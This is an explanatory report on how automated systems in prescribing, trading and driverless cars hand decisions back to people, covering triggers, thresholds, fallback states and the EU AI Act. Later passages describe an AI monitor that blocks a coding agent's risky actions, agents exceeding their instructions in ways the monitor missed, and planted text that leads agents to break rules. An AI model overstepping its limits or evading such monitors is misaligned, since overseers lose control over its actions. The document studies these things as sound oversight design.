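# When automated systems should hand control back to people in healthcare, finance and robotics

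## What it means for a system to hand back authority

An automated system hands back authority when it passes a decision, or control of a task, to a person. This step is usually called *escalation*. Aircraft autopilots have done it for decades. Software that renews prescriptions, sends orders to stock exchanges or drives taxis now needs a way to do it too, because nobody approves each action it takes.

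Handing back authority can go well, go badly or not happen at all. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a program that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the program to pass a case to a physician if a prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In April 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis passed ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The cars did not recognize the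 signs, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive*, so they did not call for help.

Only the Utah design identifies doubtful cases on its own. At Knight, people could see that something was wrong but had no ready way to act on it. In Phoenix, the cars kept driving as though the road were open.

### Four forms of reversion

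Authority can revert to people in four ways, which make very different demands on the people concerned.

In a *referral*, the system sends one case to a person and carries on with the rest. Utah's program refers the conflicting dose to a physician, who can read the file before deciding.

*Approval* holds an action until a person confirms it. For the first 250 patients in Utah, a licensed physician must check every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The program was still at that stage in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to the state medical board's call to suspend the program immediately.

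*Real-time control* puts a person in charge of a task while it is under way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and drive the car to a nearby garage while Waymo staff advised him.

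*Suspension* withdraws the system's permission to act, everywhere or for a whole class of cases. Knight needed a suspension because no one can check millions of orders one at a time in 45 minutes. A suspension can also be partial. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

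A system that relies on human approval can end up suspending its work when too many requests arrive at once. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant for approval and wait for confirmation before crossing. This normally takes little time. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, 829 of the company's cars drove in the affected area at some point. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its ride service, as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission.

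### What escalation is not

Three neighboring arrangements also put people in charge of machines, and designers sometimes count them as escalation.

In a *human override*, the person steps in without being asked. The police officer's action was an override because he decided to move the car, and he did so by controlling it in real time. Escalation works only if the system detects its own trouble, while override works only if a person notices it. People are less reliable at noticing when long stretches of smooth running have dulled their readiness. A design that relies on only one of these mechanisms has no backup when the system or person responsible for detecting trouble misses it.

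*After-the-fact review* comes too late to change the decision under review. After the first 250 patients, Utah's physicians check the renewals of the next 1,000 only once the program has issued them, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. These checks can find a bad pattern and protect later patients, but a patient whose renewal was wrong may already have the pills. The agreement calls the checks both before and after issue "review", so a reader could easily miss that physicians can no longer stop a renewal after the first phase.

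A *shutdown* stops the machine but leaves open who does the work next. Suspension, as a form of reversion, also determines who takes over. For example, patients go back to their doctors, or a firm's staff decide which orders to send and when the router may restart. For some machines, a shutdown alone is dangerous, such as cutting the power to a car at freeway speed.

### Authority and control

*Authority* is the right to decide, while *control* means acting directly on the patient, the market or the steering. The same party often has both, but not always. In the first phase of the Utah program, the software controls nearly all the work: it takes the medication history, screens for drug interactions and reaches a recommendation. The physician keeps the authority. Knight's staff were worse off. They had the right to stop the router, and senior people saw large positions building up when the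 market opened, but the router kept control because the firm had given staff no quick way to stop it.

Remote assistance for driverless cars is a disputed case. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants who respond to requests from the car and offer advice that the software "can decide to use or reject". On that account, both authority and control stay with the car. The self-driving safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing it. He argues that an assistant who supplies the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and that calling the answer "one additional input" doesn't show otherwise, since an accelerator pedal is also just an input to a computer. He suggests that during a request, which lasts a few tens of seconds, the car in effect drops to a lower level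 of automation in which a human shares the driving.

The San Francisco blackout gives Koopman's point some weight. Even if the software could reject advice, some cars did not move until an assistant answered, so for those minutes a person with no formal authority over the car decided whether it moved. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask what the machine does when no advice arrives, as well as what it may do with advice it receives.

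It is also tempting to assume that authority should always end up with the human. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this depends on the situation, and they use a simple model of braking to show why. Suppose the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. If its two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing a crash are:

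- with a warning: P(computer recognizes the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)
- with automatic braking: P(computer recognizes the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning prevents about 75 percent of crashes and the automatic brakes about 94 percent. The difference comes entirely from the human response. Automatic braking has its own risk, because braking on a false alarm may get the car hit from behind, whereas a false warning only annoys the driver. Authority in this example passes from the person to the machine, the opposite direction to escalation, but the example still shows that giving a person the final decision helps only if that person can make it in the time available.

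### The working vocabulary, in one example

The *operating envelope* is the written description of the cases and conditions in which a system may act alone, and the actions it may take. Doctronic's covers refills of 30, 60 or 90 days for Utah residents with a verified identity. The drug must be among the 192 entries on an approved list, and a licensed provider must already have prescribed it. The program may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, so mistakes with listed drugs can still cause harm. Strictly speaking, the envelope is empty until the first 250 patients are through, because the program issues nothing without a physician before then.

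A *trigger* is a measurable condition that causes escalation. The newer prescription with a different dose is a good trigger because a computer can compare two records. Patients and pharmacists can also cause escalation by asking for a physician. Another of Doctronic's triggers applies when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", which needs more work before anyone can measure it.

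A *threshold* is the value of a measured quantity at which a trigger fires. Doctronic's escalation protocol gives no figures, but as a hypothetical example, the program could estimate the probability that a physician would approve the renewal and send the case to a physician whenever the estimate falls below 98 percent. A threshold has no effect until someone connects it to a trigger. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's exposure. The SEC found that the screen staff used to watch positions did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

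A *hard stop* is a trigger that always escalates, regardless of the system's confidence. Utah's ban on automated renewals of controlled substances is one example. A program may not renew an opioid prescription even with 99.9 percent confidence that the patient should have more, and the decision stays with a human prescriber. Hard stops usually mark the edge of the envelope, while thresholds sort the cases inside it. But a hard stop works only if the system detects the condition that triggers it, and the Phoenix cars did not detect the closed ramps.

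The *fallback state* is what the system does after a trigger fires, until a person takes over or indefinitely if nobody does. In Utah the natural fallback is to issue no prescription. A short delay is safe for many drugs, but unsafe for a patient who runs out of a blood thinner. Doctronic promises immediate physician attention in urgent cases but gives no deadline for the others. If the program cannot match the patient to the prescription, it gives the patient a technical support address and ends the process.

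Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied software assistants that managed a research group's meetings. An assistant that handed a decision to its user and waited could hold up everyone else, and if it had asked by email, it might not know whether the user had read the message. Their remedy was to plan a sequence of steps in advance. The assistant first tries to decide. If it cannot, it tells the others to expect a delay and then passes the decision to the user. Announcing the delay has a drawback, but it allows time for a better decision.

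The remaining terms describe how well an arrangement performs. Suppose the program receives 1,000 requests, decides 850 alone and sends 150 to physicians. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides without a person, is 85 percent. If a later audit finds that 10 of the 850 should have gone to a physician, those are *missed escalations*. If the program would have handled 110 of the 150 correctly, those are *unneeded escalations*, which took up physicians' time. *Calibration* is how closely the program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 98 in 100 of the renewals to which it gives 98 percent should prove correct. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the moment the person is in control. A physician is in control once they have the case open and can decide it, not when a message reaches their inbox.

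### From fixed levels to adjustable autonomy

The idea that automation comes in degrees goes back to work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer that does it and decides whether to tell anyone. In the middle are a computer that acts if a person approves and one that acts unless a person objects in time. A designer could read this scale as a choice to make once. By the late 1990s researchers were working on *adjustable autonomy*, in which the level changes during operation as the situation does. Scerri and colleagues ran their software assistants around the clock for months, and the software made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone and when to ask, weighing the expected harm from error, delay and interruption. Users sometimes wanted a guarantee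 that a particular decision would reach them whatever the result of the calculation, so the researchers added constraints that could force a transfer and were effectively hard stops.

### The order of the work

A designer has to make several decisions in order, because each depends on the ones before it. The first is whether a person should take over at all. A physician with time to study the chart may well do better than the program, but a passenger woken at freeway speed probably will not do better than the car. If a person can help, the designer next defines what triggers a handover. Many triggers will depend on how likely the system is to be wrong, so someone has to estimate that likelihood and check the estimate against real outcomes. A threshold is meaningful only after that check, and choosing it also determines how many cases reach people each day. Those people need the information,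 time and practice to act on the cases they receive. Finally, the designer has to test the whole arrangement, including what happens when every car needs help at once or when nobody responds.

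## Deciding whether a person should take over at all

Passing a case to a person takes time and sometimes replaces a good decision with a worse one, so a designer needs a reason to do it. People usually give one of five reasons, and often use the phrase "human in the loop" to cover several at once. Separating them helps because an arrangement that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

### Five grounds for reversion

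The most familiar reason to hand over a case is that a person would decide it better in the time available. The person must be right more often than the system on the cases it would pass on, and must decide before the delay does harm, but need not be more accurate overall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are routine and 100 are difficult. The system gets 95 percent of the routine cases and 60 percent of the difficult ones right, while a person gets 85 percent of either kind right. Working alone, the system makes 915 correct decisions and the person makes 850. If the system keeps the routine cases and passes on the difficult ones, the total rises to 940. But if people get only 55 percent of the difficult cases right, the total drops to 910, and the system should have kept them all. The argument for handing over also fails when the person has too little time, as when a driver must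 react to a collision warning.

A person may also *have information that the system lacks*. This matters a great deal in psychiatry, which relies heavily on what patients say about themselves. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, warn that clinicians may disregard a patient who reports escalating suicidal thoughts if an AI system has rated the risk as low. Missing information is a reason to hand over control only if the person can obtain it in time and will give it proper weight. A physician who sees only the file the program used has no extra information, so the referral achieves little unless the physician also calls the patient. If the missing fact is easy to record, it makes more sense to give it to the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that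 an agency whose algorithm ignores an essential factor should change the algorithm or stop using it. He says staff cannot reliably add the factor themselves, because people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures.

When an action cannot be undone, waiting is useful because it keeps the choice open. A surgical robot cannot put back tissue it has cut away, but if it pauses, it can still cut later. This is a reason to hand over control only if a person will be the one to learn something during the delay. A second laboratory result might settle the question without a handover. Handing over also achieves nothing if the request sits in a queue and nobody looks at it until the deadline. The argument for waiting fails when waiting could also do irreversible harm, as it may for a patient who runs out of a blood thinner. The section on thresholds gives a formula for weighing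 the harms of acting and waiting.

Some decisions call for *someone who can answer for them*, or whom the affected person accepts as a judge. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less trustworthy and less fair than decisions by humans, and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. This reason for involving a person may hold even if the person makes more mistakes, so accuracy figures can't refute it. But to make the decision rather than just sign it, the person must be able to decide otherwise, which takes information, time and the authority to refuse.

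The last ground is that *the same machine error would repeat across many cases*. If a program issues 10,000 renewals and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that spoils every renewal, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Such a fault can be hard to notice. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a clinical system that keeps running within its normal range while it becomes less useful, for example because the patient population has changed.

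Referring individual cases to a person is a poor defense against an error the system repeats. Each wrong renewal may look reasonable to the physician who sees it, so catching and stopping the pattern takes someone who watches the totals and can suspend the program. People can also err in the same direction, and spreading decisions across many of them does not remove an error that most share. According to the evidence Green collected, US judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and order detention instead.

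### Do people decide better?

Experiments mainly test the first of these claims, that a person would decide better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ran the broadest early test, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

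Combinations of people and AI performed better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, using only the stronger of the two would have given better results than combining them.

That average hides a split that matters more to a designer. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, show both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

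| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people know when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, a person who is less accurate than the system may not know when to correct it.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's input. That is much closer to approval than to referral, so the analysis doesn't show that escalation fails. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

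Later work has mostly confirmed the overall pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the losses might be fading. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their meta-analysis with a much larger analysis, limited to generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and by October 26, 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a wider margin than before (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

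The new analysis is also relevant to escalation, because combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many features separately and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the finding is consistent with the three experiments in the earlier analysis.

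*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with a language model and 74 percent for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. Better workflows can help. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians used a system that showed its own diagnosis beside theirs and commented on the disagreements. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 percent and those who gave theirs first averaged 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, though its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. Written cases favor the AI because they contain all the facts anyone will get, so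 a physician cannot contribute anything learned by examining the patient.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think much of the pessimism comes from how researchers design their experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical participant had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no information about which answers were correct. That gives participants little chance to work out when the AI is reliable. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. When people received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero). When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair did clearly worse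 than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues do not claim that it caused the improvement. Their finding is still relevant to ordinary practice, because a physician who works through a queue of referred renewals and never learns what happened to the patients is in much the same position as the participants who did badly.

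Designers cannot assume that a person will improve on a system that is already better at the task, and this will apply to more tasks as systems improve. To justify referral, they need evidence about the specific cases that a trigger would send to people, because average performance across all cases can make referral look more or less useful than it is.

### When oversight protects the wrong party

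More broadly, Green objects that governments have required human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. He compared 41 documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, with research on how people use algorithms, in which people often performed poorly as overseers. London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's output often made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced but did not eliminate people's tendency to defer to machines. Green attributes much of this to the difficulty of the job. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

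He argues that such a policy is worse than useless, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody would trust on its own, and the person doing the check gets blamed when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the technology was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, while the people who chose the technology avoided blame.

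*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that gave a false picture.

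The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, began with a handover. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the rules leave only the pilot at fault. A designer of any escalation procedure can create the same problem by treating the system's job as finished once it has requested a handover.

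Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, or that automation has made flying much safer, and she does not think crumple zones are inevitable. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, public blame fell on the computer and its manufacturer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain, and months of inquiry had traced the fault by the time the press reported the accidents. Madeira and colleagues propose a similar principle for dividing responsibility in psychiatry, with developers, hospitals and clinicians each answering for what they controlled and could have prevented. Courts have not settled on such a rule.

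A good reply to Green, much of it his own, is that oversight sometimes works. Staff who screened child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and people do better if they commit to a preliminary answer before they see the machine's. Because the result depends on how oversight is arranged, an organization can test an arrangement before relying on it. Green wants to make this compulsory for government agencies, which would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then win public approval before using it. The obvious way to test a referral scheme is to give staff a sample of past cases, including some that the system got wrong, and compare their decisions with the system's.

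A trial of this kind can test the claim that people are unable to correct the system, but not Green's further objection that some systems, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with perfect oversight. If a system is unjust in this way, the remedy is not to use it at all. For the prescription programs and trading software that concern most designers, Green is right that whoever adds a person as a safeguard should show that the person makes decisions safer.

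### What European law requires

Some rules put a person in charge whatever a trial finds. The most general is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The organization that uses the system assigns the overseers, and the design must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

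- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly gives people a right to override the system. It does not require a person to approve each decision or specify when the system must hand over to one. A firm could therefore comply and still have a system that never hands a decision to a person. The main exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border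 authorities.

Asking overseers to "remain aware" of overreliance is also weaker than showing that they resist it, and Green's evidence gives little reason to think awareness is enough. The word "effectively" could set a stricter requirement if regulators read it as a demand for proof. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They cite a survey in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

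Hospitals have more time to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, now have until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028, a date that the leasing industry federation Leaseurope also gives. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* take industrial robots and other machinery out of the full high-risk regime and instruct the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, which should also apply by August 2, 2028. The section on finance covers customers' separate rights against automated credit decisions.

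### A checklist for each class of case

For each type of case, a designer can ask whether the law requires a person to decide, whether a person would decide better than the system, and whether the system should stop and wait. The legal question comes first because the system's accuracy doesn't change what the law requires.

A person must decide if:

- a law, license or contract reserves the decision to a human, or
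- the organization wants a named person to answer for the decision.

In either case, check that this person has the information, time and authority to refuse. If not, change the arrangement before using it.

A person would decide better if:

- on past cases that the trigger would have sent, people were right more often than the system alone
- they can decide before the delay does harm, counting the time a case spends in the queue
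- any advantage that depends on extra information is real, because they can actually obtain it
- they find out how their decisions turned out, so that they can learn when to trust the system.

If the first two conditions fail, sending the case to a person delays the decision without making it safer. The system may handle the case itself if it is accurate enough. Otherwise, the case should be outside the system's operating envelope.

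The system should stop, and nobody should decide in haste, if:

- nobody can undo the action, and waiting may bring new information
- neither the system nor a person can reach a sound decision in the time left
- the same fault may have affected many cases, which calls for suspending the whole class.

Before choosing to stop, check that stopping is safe for the patient, the customer or the other people on the road.

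More than one response can apply to the same request. If only a prescriber may renew an opioid and none is on duty until morning, the program should hold the request, tell the patient when to expect an answer, and say where to go if the patient cannot wait.

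## Writing the triggers and choosing who can fire them

Once a designer has decided which cases should go to a person, the system needs triggers that detect those cases. The designer also has to choose where each trigger runs, because a fault that corrupts a system's decisions can also keep a trigger inside that system from firing.

### Eight things a trigger can measure

Each kind of trigger tends to fail in its own way, as these invented examples show.

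| What the trigger measures | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Case outside scope | A program for personal loans receives an application for a business loan | The applicant ticks the wrong box, and the program checks only the box |
| Missing or poor data | A patient's last kidney test is more than a year old | The database stores "no result" as "normal" |
| Low confidence | A program that reads scans gives its best diagnosis a 60 percent probability | The program is wrong and gives 99 percent |
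| Unfamiliar input | A robot's camera shows an object unlike any in its training images | The object looks ordinary but means something new, such as a stop sign lying in the back of a truck |
| Disagreement between models | Two fraud models score the same payment 30 points apart | Both learned from the same records and make the same mistake |
| Large or irreversible action | A program prepares a payment of more than $50,000 | The program splits the sum into smaller payments |
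| Fault in the system | A robot arm's motor draws far more current than the movement needs | The fault also disables the software that reports faults |
| Request by the affected person | A borrower asks for a person to reconsider a refusal | The program does not recognize a request in unexpected words |

Triggers based on low confidence, unfamiliar input or disagreement between models depend on estimating how likely the system is to be wrong, which the next section covers. The other triggers compare a recorded fact with a rule, so a designer can usually write and test them first.

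Many of these failures happen because the trigger relies on the same information as the decision it is supposed to check. If a program for personal loans misclassifies a business loan as personal, it will also classify the loan as within its scope. The driverless cars in Phoenix had this problem when they failed to recognize the ramp closure signs. It helps to use triggers that draw on different information and to let any one of them send the case to a person, so that a high confidence score does not cancel out a missing test result.

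Extra triggers produce more false alarms. If eight triggers each fire wrongly on 1 percent of cases, independently of one another, about 7.7 percent of cases (1 − 0.99⁸) will go to a person needlessly.

Agreement between models is weak evidence unless the models would make different mistakes. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes a 2001 paper of the same name by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha found that dividing development effort among several versions of a program can make the whole more or less reliable, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core component matters more than the amount of diversity.

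A limit on large actions has to take earlier actions into account. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that a series of actions can cause harm even when the rules allow each one. He is writing about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions such as running commands. If an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the company, a rule that examines one action at a time may allow both, so the trigger also has to check what the agent did earlier in the session. Similarly, a limit on the day's total payments would catch six payments of $49,000 that a limit on single payments would miss.

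### A complete trigger

A trigger has to specify a condition, who receives the case, what the system does in the meantime and when it may start again. The table below shows all eight fields for a hypothetical robot that carries medicines between hospital wards.

| Field | Entry for the robot | What goes wrong if it is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The robot's estimate of its own position error, ten times a second | The rule says "when navigation is unreliable", which no program can check |
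| Threshold | More than 30 centimeters | Each installer picks a value, and robots on different floors behave differently |
| How long it must persist | 2 seconds without a break | One bad reading stops the robot |
| Recipient | The porter on duty for that floor, by phone | The alert appears on a shared screen, and everyone assumes someone else is going |
| Response deadline | 3 minutes to reach the robot | Nobody can tell a slow response from no response |
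| Fallback state | Brake to a stop, lock the drawers, turn on a warning light | The robot keeps driving on a position that may be wrong |
| Default if nobody answers | Call the shift supervisor after 3 minutes; after 10, the pharmacy sends replacement medicines by hand | The robot waits all night with an antibiotic that a patient needed at eight |
| Condition for resuming | A porter has moved the robot to a marked point, and the error has stayed below 10 centimeters for 30 seconds | The error drops to 29 centimeters, the robot sets off, and it stops again a few meters later |

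Doctronic's trigger for "clinical complexity" has the first two fields blank.

A longer setting in the persistence field reduces false stops but delays genuine ones. At ten readings a second, the sensor produces 36,000 an hour. If one in 1,000 is falsely high, a trigger that fires on a single reading will stop the robot about 36 times an hour. Requiring 20 high readings in a row removes nearly all of those stops, provided the false readings are isolated. If a passing bed blocks the sensor for three seconds, the trigger will still fire. Twenty readings take two seconds, so in a genuine alarm a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels 2 meters before the trigger fires and, if it brakes at 0.5 meters per second squared, another meter before it stops. The 30-centimeter threshold therefore has to be low enough for the robot to drive 3 more meters safely.

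The deadline depends on how many requests arrive together. One porter can reach one robot in three minutes, but a failure of the hospital's wireless network might stop a dozen at once. The San Francisco power cut similarly produced more requests than Waymo's staff could answer. The default has to work even when nobody answers.

A fallback state can be something short of a complete stop. For AI agents, Tallam lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back its effects. In his design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it. Blocking unapproved actions by default is sensible when an agent is sending a file, but would be dangerous for a ventilator.

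### Who can fire it

*The system itself* is often the first to have the relevant information, such as a low score or a missing record, but its judgment is also what is in question. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI agent check a set of rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or escalate. They argue that this produces more consistent compliance than outside controls, but acknowledge that the same question can get different rulings on different runs, and that text planted by an attacker can lead an agent to break the rules. A hard stop has to hold every time, so it should not depend on self-checking alone.

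*A separate monitor* watches the system from outside. The AI company Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, and began turning it on by default for many users in August 2026. A second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent may then look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the agent is running unattended when it reaches that limit, the program ends the run because there is nobody to ask, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can also write fixed rules that block an action or require approval. Anthropic says these rules take effect before the monitor sees the action,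 so the monitor cannot override them.

A supervising person can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for, but approving routine requests wears down their attention. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused only six that the monitor missed, so using both would have stopped very few more than the monitor alone.

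The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Still, ordinary users approve 97 percent of such requests. But they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people review a few substantial decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

In an earlier test, the monitor missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the monitor on high-stakes infrastructure.

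*An outside authority*, such as a regulator, a stock exchange or a cloud provider, can impose a stop that the operator does not want or has not thought of. It usually knows less than the operator about individual cases and often acts on a whole class of cases at once. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving came only after a series of incidents.

The speed required often determines who or what can fire a trigger. A regulator may need days to act, and a person needs at least seconds. If a machine must stop within a fraction of a second, only software or hardware can fire the trigger.

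### The Simplex architecture

A monitor on a moving machine has to act before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers often use the *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Sha's 2001 paper. It combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple, verified one. A monitor selects which of them controls the machine.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 meter per second toward a closed door and can brake at 0.5 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 1 meter.

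1. Engineers define the *admissible* states, meaning those that satisfy every safety limit. Here, that is any position short of the door.
2. They then work out the *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. At a distance d from the door, the robot's speed must be no more than √(2ad). At 1 meter per second, it must be at least 1 meter away.
3. Ten times a second, the complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that would result.
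4. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brakes.

When the robot is 1.05 meters from the door, the complex controller's next command is to continue at full speed. By the next check the robot would be 0.95 meters away, too close to stop, so the monitor switches now and the robot stops 5 centimeters short of the door. If the monitor waited until the robot broke a safety limit, the robot would already have hit the door. The definitions in steps 1 and 2 follow *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020).

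The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its complex controller runs alongside a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Engineers can make the main controller as complex as they like without verifying the safety mechanism again.

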